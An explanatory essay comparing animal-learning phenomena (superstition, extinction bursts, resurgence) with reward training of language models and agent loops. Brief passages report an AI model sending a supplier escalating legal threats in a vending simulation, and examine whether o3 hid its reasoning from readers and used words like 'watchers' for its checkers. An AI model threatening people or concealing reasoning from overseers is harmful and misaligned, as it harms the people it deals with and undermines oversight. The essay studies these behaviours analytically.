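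Behavior analysts call it a contingency when a consequence depends on the behavior. Skinner's clock delivered food whatever the pigeon did, whereas the Nerdy reward tended to be higher when the response mentioned a goblin. The reward may instead have favored other playful features of those responses. Replacing each creature with an ordinary word and scoring the response again would show whether the creatures themselves raised the score, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test. Even if the reward favored only the playfulness that came with the goblins, it still caused them to spread.

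The reward applied only under the Nerdy instruction, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that instruction. Developers also reuse models' responses as demonstrations, and the demonstrations for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

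OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality after release, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. A habit that began with a reward in one model may reach the next model through demonstrations, before the next model's own reward training starts.

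### Strange words in written reasoning

Models rewarded for correct answers usually write out their reasoning first, and some of that reasoning becomes very odd. OpenAI's o3 wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" and used the word "marinade" thousands of times more often than people do. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes, including the following.

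The words could be a by-product. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then always wears them. If a model happens to repeat a word during a successful solution, training makes the repetition more likely along with the good reasoning. Skinner explained superstition the same way. As with "Certainly", the explanation is incomplete because failed attempts also contain pointless repetitions.

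Alternatively, the words could be a working part of the computation. They might be a private vocabulary, or help the model leave a repetitive line of reasoning. A third possibility is that the wording may simply drift, because the checker grades only the answer and nothing keeps the wording fixed.

1a3orn also considers whether o3 was hiding its reasoning from human readers. If so, the odd words should be most common in tests of its alignment, where people are likely to read the reasoning. But o3 used "marinade" more often on science questions, at 8,344 times the rate in human text, than in alignment tests, at 6,943 times.

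Removing the words should help distinguish the other explanations. Performance should fall a lot if the words are a working language, somewhat if they help the model start afresh, and little or not at all if they are a by-product. If the cause is drift, penalizing unusual language should not lower performance. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered R1's accuracy, which is evidence against drift as the whole explanation. However, switching between English and Chinese may have little to do with "marinade".

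*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows how much the result of a deletion test can depend on the problem. It replaced models' entire reasoning with filler of the same length. On a task that required combining a series of permutations, every model fell to the baseline. On a retrieval task, Qwen3-32B lost only 2 percentage points on the short version but 80 when the task was four times as long. A deletion test on easy problems could therefore miss part of the reasoning that the model needs on harder ones.

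A token can be useful even if it means nothing to people. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained models to reason in invented tokens, and performance fell when the researchers shuffled the tokens or cut the sequence short.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues tried adding a habit instead of removing one. They used fixed rules to insert "Wait", a word common in reward-trained models' reasoning, into a base model's solutions, but this did not reproduce the gain from reward training. When they forced "Wait" after an opening "Alright", accuracy fell from the base model's usual 10.0% to 0.26%. The word may accompany useful checking without causing it, and in the wrong place it can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

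Comparing o3 at different stages of training gives better evidence of where its odd words came from. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 rarely used "watchers" and "scoreboard" early in its reward training. It later used them more often, and more often to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking its work. This looks like the drift in meaning that 1a3orn describes, though a word for the grader could also be useful to the model.

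The repetitions seem to have a different origin. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were relatively infrequent before o3's alignment training. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning attributes most of the repetition to that training, which used demonstrations of written reasoning. If so, neither coincidence nor an unintended reward explains most of it.

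The post examines another model, DeepSeek V3.2, whose reasoning becomes more clipped as it goes on. In puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg". "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two, and one abbreviated passage of 92 tokens came to 89 with the full words restored, so the developers' penalty on long reasoning does not seem to explain the abbreviations. Chinese phrases in such reasoning also contained mistakes that people make when they type by sound. The post concludes that the model was imitating hurried human notes, a tendency it would have had before reward training. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion tested it on the model from before that training.

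The closest case to true superstition comes from a small reasoning model described in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). Occasionally an unused token or a rare character, such as a Tibetan one, interrupted the model's reasoning, and the text that followed mostly continued as if it weren't there. The most probable token there was usually a sensible continuation, often "the", but the program had sampled one of the many extremely improbable alternatives. The report argues that these tokens then become self-reinforcing because they occur in solutions that earn reward.

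All the conditions for Skinner's explanation are present there, but the report doesn't compare successful and failed attempts that contain the tokens, and failures should make the tokens less likely. Meta saw both effects in one of its own models, according to a passage quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually lowered reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later, after some attempts containing it had succeeded.

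### Four tests

A developer can use four tests to investigate a habit. The last column of the table covers habits that look useless but help the model solve problems.

| Test | Coincidence | Unintended reward | Earlier tendency | Useful habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score matched responses with and without it | Same average score | Higher with it | Same average score | Higher with it |
| Look at the model before reward training | Rarer | Rarer | Already common | Either |
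| Repeat the training with new random seeds | Differs between runs | Returns in most runs | Returns in most runs | Returns in most runs |
| Delete it and measure accuracy | No change | No change | No change | Accuracy falls |

Scoring matched responses is the easiest test because the developer can use attempts saved from training. The responses should answer the same input, and the scores should include every reward used in training, since a word that doesn't affect the reward for correct answers may raise a personality reward. Editing the habit out of a response and scoring both versions is an even better test, provided the edited version still reads naturally.

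The developer needs saved versions of the model from several stages of training for the second test. A developer who compared only o3's first and last versions would have blamed reward training for repetitions that mostly appeared afterwards. A habit can also have more than one source. Qwen already wrote code often before training with random rewards made it do so more.

Deleting words may make a model do worse simply because it has to continue from unfamiliar text. To measure this effect, the developer can delete the same number of unimportant words from other solutions. The developer should also let the model write the rest of the solution after each deletion, since removing a word from a finished solution can't change the steps that the word influenced.

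The seed test comes closest to what Skinner did with his pigeons. A random seed determines which responses the program draws and the order of the problems, so runs with different seeds have different accidents. If accidents create the habits, each run should develop its own, as most of Skinner's birds did. Timberlake and Lucas's birds all behaved nearly alike on the same schedule, which pointed to a cause the birds shared. For models, that shared cause could be the starting model or the reward, so the seed test has to be used with the first two tests.

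In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) ran a version of this test. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, with five seeds for reward training and five for demonstration training. They then gave other models the first part of each solution, without the question, and had them predict the answer it would reach. The harder the answer was to predict, the further the language had presumably drifted.

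For Llama and Gemma, the solutions were harder to follow after reward training than after demonstration training, even when the readers were copies of the same model trained the same way with other seeds. If reward training always led to the same new dialect, those copies should have been able to follow one another's solutions well. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction.

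Qwen showed almost no extra drift, and its copies trained with rewards understood one another better than its copies trained on demonstrations did. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore think drift occurs when a model has to find new behavior. They also prove that demonstrations limit how far the language of the reasoning can drift, while a reward for the answer alone does not.

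The evidence for separate directions is weaker than it sounds. All the copies trained on demonstrations had imitated the same solutions, so they would follow one another's writing more easily. The reward-trained copies may simply have written less clearly. A stronger test would be to count particular words and phrases in each run and check whether the ones that had become common differed from run to run.

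### Clicks and credit for single steps

Clicker training reduces accidental reinforcement by marking the exact moment of the right response. The trainer must first follow the click with food many times, until the click itself becomes a reinforcer.

With a model, the difficulty is knowing which tokens deserve credit, rather than delay. A trainer can see a dog sit, but a checker that reads only the final answer can't assess the steps. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) points out that even a perfect checker rewards a lucky guess that follows inconclusive reasoning. But many wrong attempts contain reasoning that was on the right path.

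In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "positive-credit contamination" for one part of this problem, in which erroneous or irrelevant tokens in a correct solution get the same positive credit as the rest. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in successful attempts by a small Qwen model. At each check during the first 50 updates, the sampled attempts contained between 1,942 and 3,119 such tokens. In one correct geometry solution, a fragment of Korean and the word "Daisy" interrupted the text. Those tokens got the solution's advantage of 2.65, which is what GRPO gives the only correct attempt in a group of eight.

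In an artificial task where the value of every step was known, crediting each step separately worked better than giving all steps the same credit. The difference grew with longer sequences, fewer good choices and smaller groups. Real solutions come without such labels, so the team's method, TACO, treats surprising tokens as suspect. If $p$ is the probability of the token that the model wrote, and $H$ is the entropy of its choices at that point, the token's risk score is

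$$r = \log\frac{1}{p} - H - \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first term measures how surprising the token was, and $H$ is the surprise to expect on average at that point. The setting $\alpha$, normally 0.01, determines how much extra surprise is acceptable. If $r$ is positive and the attempt has a positive advantage, TACO multiplies the token's advantage by

$$w = 1 - \lambda\,(1 - e^{-r})$$

where $\lambda$ is normally 0.9. Suppose the token had a probability of 0.0001. If the model was nearly certain of a different token, with an entropy of 0.1, then $r$ is about 4.5 and the token keeps 11% of its credit. If the model was very uncertain, with an entropy of 5, $r$ is negative and the token keeps all of it.

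Four models with up to 7 billion weights averaged 2.2 to 3.2 points higher on eight tests when trained with TACO than with GRPO. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens by the same amount did not help, so the gain depends on which tokens TACO selects. The smallest model averaged 31.7 when the suspect tokens kept some credit and 29.1 when they kept none. This fits the finding in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) that some improbable tokens are noise, while others, such as "wait" and "perhaps", start useful lines of reasoning.

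However, TACO detects surprise, and a habit stops being surprising once it is common, so TACO would do little about an established tic such as the goblins. It also leaves failed attempts alone, even though good steps in them are penalized along with the bad. Comparing attempts within a group partly corrects this, because a step that occurs in both right and wrong attempts is rewarded in some and penalized in others. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) lacks this correction because it makes only one attempt per problem. It tests penalizing only the tokens in a failed attempt that the model was most uncertain about.

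By July 2026, Zhang's survey had collected 69 papers on assigning credit within a model's responses, 56 of which proposed a core method. Most step scores come from a second model's judgment or prediction, and the survey treats them as proxies for a step's effect until someone has checked them by experiment. This means returning to the exact state before the step, trying both the step and an alternative, letting each continue many times, and comparing the average rewards.

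Records of past attempts can't always replace this experiment. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of two tools an agent uses, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The records don't show what the other tool would have done in the same situation, so the first tool could be much better or much worse than the second. Returning to an earlier state is fairly easy in a mathematics solution, because the program can feed the same text back in. It is much harder when an agent has changed files or web pages, and it takes a lot of computation when an attempt is long. In one set of programming tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

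Step-level credit partly resembles the click in clicker training. Both direct reinforcement to a particular part of what the learner did. But the click must first become a reinforcer and then bridge the delay before the reward, while a training program can multiply any token's advantage directly. Advice about when to click therefore doesn't carry over.

### Repairs and the verdict on superstition

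If a reward favored the habit, the developer has to correct that reward and then remove the habit from any responses saved as demonstrations. Assigning credit more precisely won't help in this case, because it would only credit the habit more accurately. If the habit came from demonstrations or the original training text, the developer should start with better examples.

The simplest way to deal with accidents is to prevent them. ZAYA1's developers used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are far less probable than the most likely one. In their most degraded test version, this reduced the share of responses flagged for random tokens from 19.9% to 0.1%. They recommend excluding the same tokens when the training program computes the update, so that the probabilities it uses match those used to write the response.

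The resemblance to superstition is still only superficial, and the goblins and most of o3's repetitions have better explanations. Random tokens like ZAYA1's could change this conclusion, but someone would have to show that different tokens become common in runs with different seeds, even though attempts with them score no better than attempts without them.

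## Withdrawing reward: is there an extinction burst?

Skinner's hopping pigeon was very slow to quit after the food stopped. Behavior analysts often warn parents and teachers that a behavior that is no longer rewarded may also increase before it declines. A child whose tantrums no longer get attention may scream more for a while before screaming less. This temporary increase is called an extinction burst. If models had bursts too, a developer who stopped rewarding an unwanted behavior would have to expect more of it at first.

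### How often bursts happen

Bursts are less common than the warnings suggest. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (Lerman and Iwata, 1995) examined 113 sets of data from applied research and found a burst in 24% of them. The figure was 36% when therapists used extinction alone and 12% when they combined it with other procedures. The cases were not randomly assigned to these treatments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

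In *Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts*, Muething, Cariveau and colleagues (2024) looked at 108 clinical cases and also found bursts in 24%. But they found no consistent link between bursts and the parts of the treatment, the form of the behavior, or the reinforcer that had kept it going. Once a patient had experienced extinction, the bursts got smaller from session to session. When therapists returned to the original conditions and then restarted treatment, the bursts were no smaller or shorter than before.

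A trial published in 2024 produced a higher figure with behavior that didn't matter to anyone. Sixty-nine adults with disabilities performed a simple action, usually picking up a die and dropping it, to earn a snack or a sound they liked. According to Vanderbilt University, where the researchers work, 26 of them (37.7%) had a burst when the reinforcers stopped. In *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated*, Lambert, Hayward and colleagues (2026) recall that people who had received very little of the reinforcer just before extinction were more likely to persist than people who had received nearly as much as they wanted. The effect was stronger when each reinforcer had taken a lot of work to earn. None of the four conditions prevented bursts altogether.

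Lambert and colleagues then tested in 90 adults whether how much work a person will do for a reinforcer predicts how long that person keeps working after it is withdrawn. The correlations were statistically significant but too weak to guide treatment.

### What counts as a burst

All these percentages depend on how a burst is defined. Lerman and Iwata counted one only if responding rose above its highest level before extinction. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* suggests that this strict definition is one reason they found so few bursts.

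The length of the period measured also affects whether a burst appears. Nist and Shahan (2021), in *The extinction burst*, reanalyzed earlier experiments from their laboratory and ran two new ones, in which rats pressed a lever for food and the food stopped partway through a session. They found far more bursts in the first minute of extinction than in averages over the session. A half-hour average hides a one-minute burst because the rat has nearly stopped pressing by the end.

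They also found more bursts when they included eating time in calculating the response rate before extinction. Suppose a rat presses 20 times a minute and spends half of each minute eating. Its rate is 20 presses per minute if eating time is included and 40 if it is excluded. If the rat presses 30 times in the first minute without food, that is a burst compared with 20 but a decline compared with 40. Both rates are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. A therapist who wants to know how often a child will hit someone needs the rate over all the time that passes. A researcher who wants to know whether losing the food made the rat press more vigorously has to leave out the time spent eating.

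Researchers can look for a burst in the force of a response instead of its rate, but the result still depends on which periods they compare. In *Response-force changes early in extinction* (2025), Alessandri and Lattal had 15 students press a sensor with one thumb for points worth a cent each. After the points stopped, only five students ever pressed harder than their hardest press in nearly all of the earlier training. But all 15 reached a higher peak force in the first minute without points than in the last minute with them. In *What is an extinction burst?* (2021), Katz and Lattal conclude that looking for one precise definition is a mistake, because the answer depends on how the behavior was maintained, how extinction began, and when and how the researcher measured.

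### Frustration or spare time

The traditional explanation for the burst is frustration. The animal expects food, gets none, and the resulting emotion makes it respond harder. But Skinner had used the same emotion to explain why pigeons peck less, since a bird flapping its wings isn't pecking. Frustration therefore explains little unless something else determines whether responding increases or decreases.

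Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, ask what purpose a burst serves. When a European badger doesn't find food quickly, it switches from digging slowly with one foreleg to digging faster with both. The extra effort lets it reach food that is just a little deeper, or find out sooner that there is none there and leave. They call this strategy "try harder". It may well explain why evolution favored bursts, but it doesn't help a therapist predict when one will happen.

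Timothy Shahan's 2022 theory explains the burst without appealing to emotion. The Shahan Lab describes it as the first quantitative theory of the burst. A rat that gets a pellet for every press spends much of its time collecting and eating pellets. When the pellets stop, the rat spends some of that time pressing instead. The increase is brief because the value of pressing falls the longer it produces no food.

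The theory belongs to a family of choice models whose equations Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) set out in *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*. The value $V$ of a response is a weighted average of the reinforcement rates $R_x$ that it has produced in the past, with recent experience counting most. For the burst, the periods are minutes, and a minute that lies $t_x$ minutes back gets the weight

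$$w_x = \frac{1/t_x}{\sum_i 1/t_i}, \qquad V = \sum_x w_x R_x$$

Responding then competes with other activities. If $V_r$ is the value of collecting and eating the food, the response rate is

$$B = \frac{kV}{V + V_r + 1/A}, \qquad A = aV$$

where $k$ is the highest possible rate and $a$ sets how strongly value energizes behavior. The term $1/A$ represents everything else the rat might do. While food is available, the theory makes the simplifying assumption that $V_r = V$. Once the food stops, there is nothing to eat and $V_r$ is zero.

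As an illustration, we can set $k = 100$ and $a = 0.05$ and compare a rat that has earned ten reinforcers a minute with one that has earned two a minute, both for half an hour.

| | Ten reinforcers a minute | Two reinforcers a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Presses per minute with food | 45 | 14 |
| After 1 minute without food | 74 | 10 |
| After 5 minutes | 50 | 4 |
| After 20 minutes | 17 | 1 |

The first rat has a clear burst that is almost over after five minutes. The second has none, because eating took up so little of its time that losing it barely matters, while the value of pressing drops just as fast. The theory explains why many animals never burst. It also fits Anselme and Güntürkün's remark that bursts mostly follow training in which every response earned food.

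Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, tested the idea by measuring the time freed from eating. Rats and pigeons received food for every response until the food stopped partway through the session. Every animal had a burst when all responses were counted, but none did when Toler left out responses made at times when the animal would previously have been eating. In a second experiment, with pigeons, bursts were most frequent when eating suddenly became impossible. They were weaker when food kept coming regardless of what the birds did, or when a different response earned it.

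*The extinction burst: Effects of reinforcement magnitude* (2025) reports two experiments in which rats earned either one pellet or six per reinforcer. Rats pressed more slowly for six, as expected if six pellets take longer to eat, and their pressing increased more in the first minute after the food stopped. Rats that had already been through extinction with one pellet had a smaller burst when they later stopped getting six, because their pressing slowed faster. The theory accounts for this only with an added term for learning to recognize that the food is gone.

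The other experiment, Shahan and Avellaneda's *The extinction burst: Effects of alternative reinforcement magnitude*, stopped the food for pressing but gave some rats an alternative source. Rats with no alternative had a robust burst. One pellet from the alternative source reduced the burst, and six reduced it further. This experimental result supports Lerman and Iwata's finding, which came from old case records, that bursts are rarer when therapists add other procedures.

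Freed time doesn't fully explain bursts. *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) put 20 rats through extinction repeatedly. Bursts continued in later rounds if they brought the food back. Otherwise, they gradually died out and did not appear when a new kind of response stopped earning food. The study concludes that the burst is learned. But a rat must burst once before the burst can be reinforced, so learning better explains why bursts last than why they start. If outbursts had sometimes been rewarded for Muething and colleagues' patients, that may explain why their bursts did not weaken from one round of treatment to the next.

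### A model whose reward stops

Suppose a model has learned to give one response 90% of the time and an alternative the other 10%, and then every response starts to receive zero reward. Every term in the policy gradient is then zero, as is every advantage in GRPO. The model therefore keeps giving the first response 90% of the time, so there is neither an extinction burst nor extinction.

The same is true in the more realistic case where a developer removes a bonus for some habit but keeps rewarding correct answers. If the habit doesn't affect correctness, training on average neither strengthens nor weakens it, as with the model that began its answers with "Certainly". Developers should therefore expect the habit to persist, whereas therapists who withhold attention from a tantrum can expect it to fade eventually.

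To get rid of the old response, the developer has to give the model a reason to do something else. Let $p$ be the probability of the old response, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before. If the old response earns $r_{\text{old}}$ and the alternative earns $r_{\text{new}}$, the average change in $z$ from one update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\Delta z = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}})$$

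If both rewards are zero, nothing changes. If the alternative earns 1 and the old response earns 0, then $\Delta z$ is negative for any $p$, so the old response becomes less common with every update. With $\eta = 1$, its probability falls from 90% to 84% after five updates, 70% after ten and 20% after twenty. The decline is slow at first because the model rarely produces the alternative.

GRPO doesn't allow even an accidental rise here. If $m$ of the 16 attempts use the alternative, the change in $z$ is

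$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\frac{\sqrt{m(16-m)}}{16}$$

This is zero when all the attempts are alike and negative otherwise. At the start, about 19% of groups contain only the old response, so the model learns nothing from them. All the other groups make the old response rarer.

### Three things that might cause a rise

Momentum is one feature of real training programs that these formulas leave out. Most developers use an optimizer that moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. Commonly, each new average is nine tenths the old average and one tenth the new gradient. If training was still making the old response more common when the rewards changed, the average keeps pushing the weights in that direction for a while.

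The table follows the example with $\eta = 1$. The rows with momentum assume that earlier training left a push of 0.09 per update toward the old response, which is the push produced by rewarding only that response when its probability is 90%.

| Rewards after the change | Old response after 5 updates | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no momentum | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| None, with momentum | 93% | 94% | 95% |
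| Alternative only, no momentum | 84% | 70% | 20% |
| Alternative only, with momentum | 92% | 92% | 87% |

In the last row, the old response rises for seven updates and then declines. The rise would look much like an extinction burst on a graph, but it comes from momentum built up under the earlier rewards, not from their loss. If the response had been stable before the change, momentum would raise it little, because its gradients would have averaged about zero, and if it had been declining, momentum would push it down further. A rat, by contrast, can burst even after weeks of steady pressing. A developer can test whether momentum caused a rise by clearing the optimizer's running averages when the rewards change and seeing whether the rise disappears.

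In the second row, when nothing earns reward, the response climbs to about 95% and stays there. This resembles the initial rise in an extinction burst, but without the decline that normally follows.

Another possible cause is a value estimate that lags behind the actual reward. Some methods use a second model to predict the reward, then subtract that prediction as a baseline. If the second model still predicts 0.9 when every response earns zero, every response gets an advantage of −0.9. This negative advantage is the closest mathematical equivalent to an animal's disappointment. Anselme and Güntürkün describe how dopamine neurons become less active when an expected reward doesn't arrive, and they compare this signal to the prediction errors used in machine learning.

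On average, though, the penalties cancel. The model gives the old response 90% of the time, and each penalty for it lowers $z$ by $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. It gives the alternative 10% of the time, and each penalty for that raises $z$ by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. In ten responses, then, an average of nine decreases of 0.09 offset one increase of 0.81. A small batch may still move the model in either direction by chance.

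Some programs also use the predictions to score the early part of a response before the final reward is known. If the second model still predicts a good result whenever the old response begins, its opening tokens keep getting positive advantages until the predictions adjust to the new rewards. The old response can therefore keep becoming more common for a while. Like momentum, this prolongs the effect of earlier rewards.

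A penalty for drifting from the original model is different, because it can make an unrewarded response decline. If $z_0$ is the value of $z$ in the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the average change is

$$\Delta z = -\eta\,\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z - z_0)$$

Suppose the original model gave the old response 30% of the time. The penalty then lowers the response's rate steadily from 90% toward 30%, with no initial rise. With $\beta = 0.01$, the initial push is about 3% as strong as the push from rewarding the alternative. The decline stops at 30%, whereas a pigeon may stop pecking almost completely. If reward training had made some response rarer than in the original model, the same penalty would make it more common again.

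The extinction burst is therefore only a superficial analogy for changes across training. Developers can easily withdraw a reward, but the update rule produces neither the burst nor the decline that follows it in animals. Shahan's explanation doesn't apply, because a model spends no time consuming its rewards. In therapy, adding an alternative reinforcer softens the burst, whereas the old response fades in training only if the developer rewards an alternative.

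### Variety, and training on wrong answers only

Extinction also makes behavior more varied, and trainers depend on this variety when they shape new behavior. The students in Alessandri and Lattal's experiment pressed with more variable force once the points stopped. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats that had earned food on certain levers began pressing others as well when the food ended. At first most of the rats kept roughly the same order of preference among the levers, but by the end of extinction most had lost it.

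A model whose attempts all earn zero reward gains no such variety, but it does change if training penalizes wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems only by making their wrong answers less probable. These models solved more problems than the original ones at every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat models that had ordinary reward training. Training only on correct answers improved accuracy with one attempt but reduced the share of problems solved when the model had many attempts, because its answers became less varied.

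Despite the title, this is punishment in the behavior analyst's sense, not negative reinforcement or extinction.

The variety comes from the fact that probabilities must sum to 1. When the program penalizes a response with probability $p_v$, its score falls and the score of every other response $u$ rises:

$$\Delta z_v = -\eta\,(1 - p_v), \qquad \Delta z_u = +\eta\,p_u$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two other answers 30% and 10% of the time. Penalizing that wrong answer once with $\eta = 1$ changes these to about 44%, 44% and 12%. Most of the lost probability goes to the likelier of the other two answers. Early in extinction, the rats likewise spread out over more levers while mostly keeping their old preferences. But the rats could stop pressing, and most of them eventually pressed much less. A model has to write something, so any probability that one response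 loses goes to the others.

Penalizing wrong answers is also similar to rewarding right ones. Giving 0 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones is the same as giving 1 and 0 and then subtracting 1 from every reward, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average policy gradient. With unlimited samples and small enough steps, the two methods would have the same effect. The differences that Zhu and colleagues saw must come from the details of real training, such as limited samples and several updates on each batch. For example, when a model already solves most problems, training only on right answers keeps raising the probability of whichever solutions it happened to write, while training only on wrong answers makes no updates on those problems.

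Penalties also don't create variety when every answer is wrong. If all responses get −1 and there is no baseline, the average update is again zero. Penalties help only because some responses aren't penalized. The variety they produce only superficially resembles the variety seen in extinction, and withholding reward won't get a stuck model to try new things.

### Agents that keep trying

Within a single task the weights are fixed, so none of these update rules applies. A model can still do things that look like a burst, such as rerunning a command that has just returned an error. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business over long periods. All of the models had some runs that went badly wrong, including loops from which they rarely recovered. One model sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over a supposedly missed delivery.

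That looks like frustration, or like an animal trying harder when its reward stops, but a model could behave the same way for at least three other reasons. It may have learned from ordinary text how an angry customer's letters progress. It may be copying its own earlier actions, because text that says the same thing ten times usually says it again. Or reward training may have taught it to persist.

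There is good evidence that models copy earlier actions. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes an agent playing the video game Pokémon that tended to repeat actions from the record of its play, instead of making new plans, once that record grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models on simple games in which each action is rewarded at its own rate. The smallest model tended to choose whichever action appeared most often in the record, even when that action earned little reward, while the largest was much less prone to this. Reward training on the games reduced the copying.

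These results are evidence against learned persistence as the general explanation, because the small model copied before it had any reward training on the games, and the training made it copy less. The results are compatible with the idea that reward can change how much a model repeats itself, since repeating a poor choice in those games lowered the model's reward. The 2026 rat study also supports this idea. Bursts lasted when they brought the food back and faded when they didn't, so a model trained where retrying works should retry more.

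Reward training on software tasks could easily encourage too much retrying. Suppose half of all failed commands fail for a temporary reason, such as a busy server, and each retry of those works half the time. The other half will never work. After $n$ failed retries, the chance that the next one works is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.5^n}{1 + 0.5^n}$$

The chance that a retry succeeds is 25% the first time, about 6% after three failures and 1.5% after five, so an agent should soon try something else. But if the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, a useless retry doesn't lower the reward until the agent reaches its limit on time or length. GRPO also gives every retry in a successful attempt the same credit as the one that worked. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward for each retry would fix the incentive, because a retry would be worth making only while its chance of success is above 2%, so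 the agent should stop after five failures.

Similarly, animals that earned food for only some responses persist longer in extinction than those that earned it every time, although they generally don't burst. Anselme and Güntürkün point out that peregrine falcons succeed in 47% of their hunts, so a falcon that gave up after one failure would starve. An agent trained on unreliable tools would probably behave more like these animals than like the rats that burst, and keep trying for a long time without trying any harder.

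Some retrying is clearly learned, since reward training made Gandhi and colleagues' models abandon dead ends more often. But abandoning a dead end means trying something different, not repeating a failed command. A researcher who only counts "retries" would miss this difference.

A direct test of whether persistence is learned from reward would compare two copies of one model. One copy trains on tasks where repeating a failed command sometimes works, and the other on tasks where only a different command does. Both then use a new tool that works 20 times in a row and fails from then on. If persistence is learned from reward, the first copy should repeat failed commands more than the second, and more than it did before training. The tool should be new because the rats with experience of unsuccessful bursts didn't burst when a new response stopped producing food. If models are similar, training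 on a few tools where repetition is useless should protect against loops with other tools.

Researchers would have to avoid the problem that Nist and Shahan found with eating time. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens to call a search tool and 400 more using the results, so it makes two calls per 1,000 tokens. When the tool starts returning errors, the agent has nothing to interpret and writes only 50 tokens after each call. It now makes almost seven calls per 1,000 tokens, although it is no more likely than before to call the tool on any given turn. Counting calls per turn avoids this false burst. To show real intensification, researchers would also have to compare the agent's behavior with its behavior while the tool was working, checking, for example, whether it moves on to riskier commands or sends several calls at once.

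Within a task, agents therefore show at most a partial counterpart to the extinction burst, and this conclusion is provisional. In both cases, an action that used to work stops working while the animal or agent is still using it, and both persist. But the agent may persist because it is copying from the record of its earlier attempts, which no one proposes as a cause in rats, and its weights don't change in response to the failures. The rat experiments suggest making sure that repetition isn't rewarded, which is easy to build into training tasks. Until someone compares the two copies, a developer whose agent is stuck in a loop might do better to shorten the record of its failed attempts, since that at least removes the text it may be copying.

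## Suppressed behavior that comes back

A child who no longer gets attention for tantrums may go months without one, then have another on the first day at a new school. Extinction makes a behavior rare without erasing what the learner knows. Behavior analysts sort relapses by what brings the old behavior back.

Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) define the main ways an extinguished response can return in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*. Resurgence is a return when conditions worsen for the response that replaced it. In one earlier experiment, adults pressed an on-screen button over 100 times a minute for points and stopped when only a second button earned them. When the second button stopped earning points, they pressed the first again, about 40 times a minute. Spontaneous recovery is a return after time away from extinction. Students playing a shooting game dropped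 from over 100 shots a minute to under 20 during extinction, then fired more than 40 a minute when they came back two days later. Renewal is a return in a different setting, as when a therapist extinguishes a behavior in the clinic and it reappears at home.

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues favor a single explanation for all three. In extinction, the learner learns not to respond under particular circumstances, and this learning carries over poorly to other circumstances. Moving to a new room, losing the reinforcer for the replacement behavior, and being away for a while all change the circumstances.

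The choice model that explains extinction bursts describes the effect of time more exactly. It weights each past experience by one divided by its age. Suppose a rat has ten daily sessions in which pressing a lever produces food, then ten in which it doesn't. A day after the last session, the sessions with food carry 19% of the total weight. After 30 more days in the home cage, they carry 44%, because the ages of the two sets of sessions are now proportionally closer. The value the model assigns to pressing the lever has more than doubled without any new sessions.

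### How often treatments come undone

Therapists see resurgence most often in functional communication training. If a child hits people to get a tablet computer, the therapist teaches the child to ask for it and stops handing it over when the child hits. Parents can't meet every request, so the therapist then thins the reinforcement by lengthening the periods in which asking doesn't work.

*Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* examined 25 such treatments in 20 people aged 2 to 19. Destructive behavior resurged in 19 of the treatments and at 47 of the 111 thinning steps (42%). A step counted as resurgence if the highest rate in the three sessions after it exceeded the highest rate in the five sessions before it. This definition is generous because, if a child's rate only fluctuated at random, the highest of the eight sessions would be one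 of the last three 37.5% of the time. Ties don't count, so children with many sessions at zero would produce fewer false alarms.

The size of the increases is more convincing. At the steps with resurgence, the peak rate rose on average from 13% to 66% of the pre-treatment rate. The behavior always declined again, but these therapists were highly trained, and a parent might give in and reinforce it.

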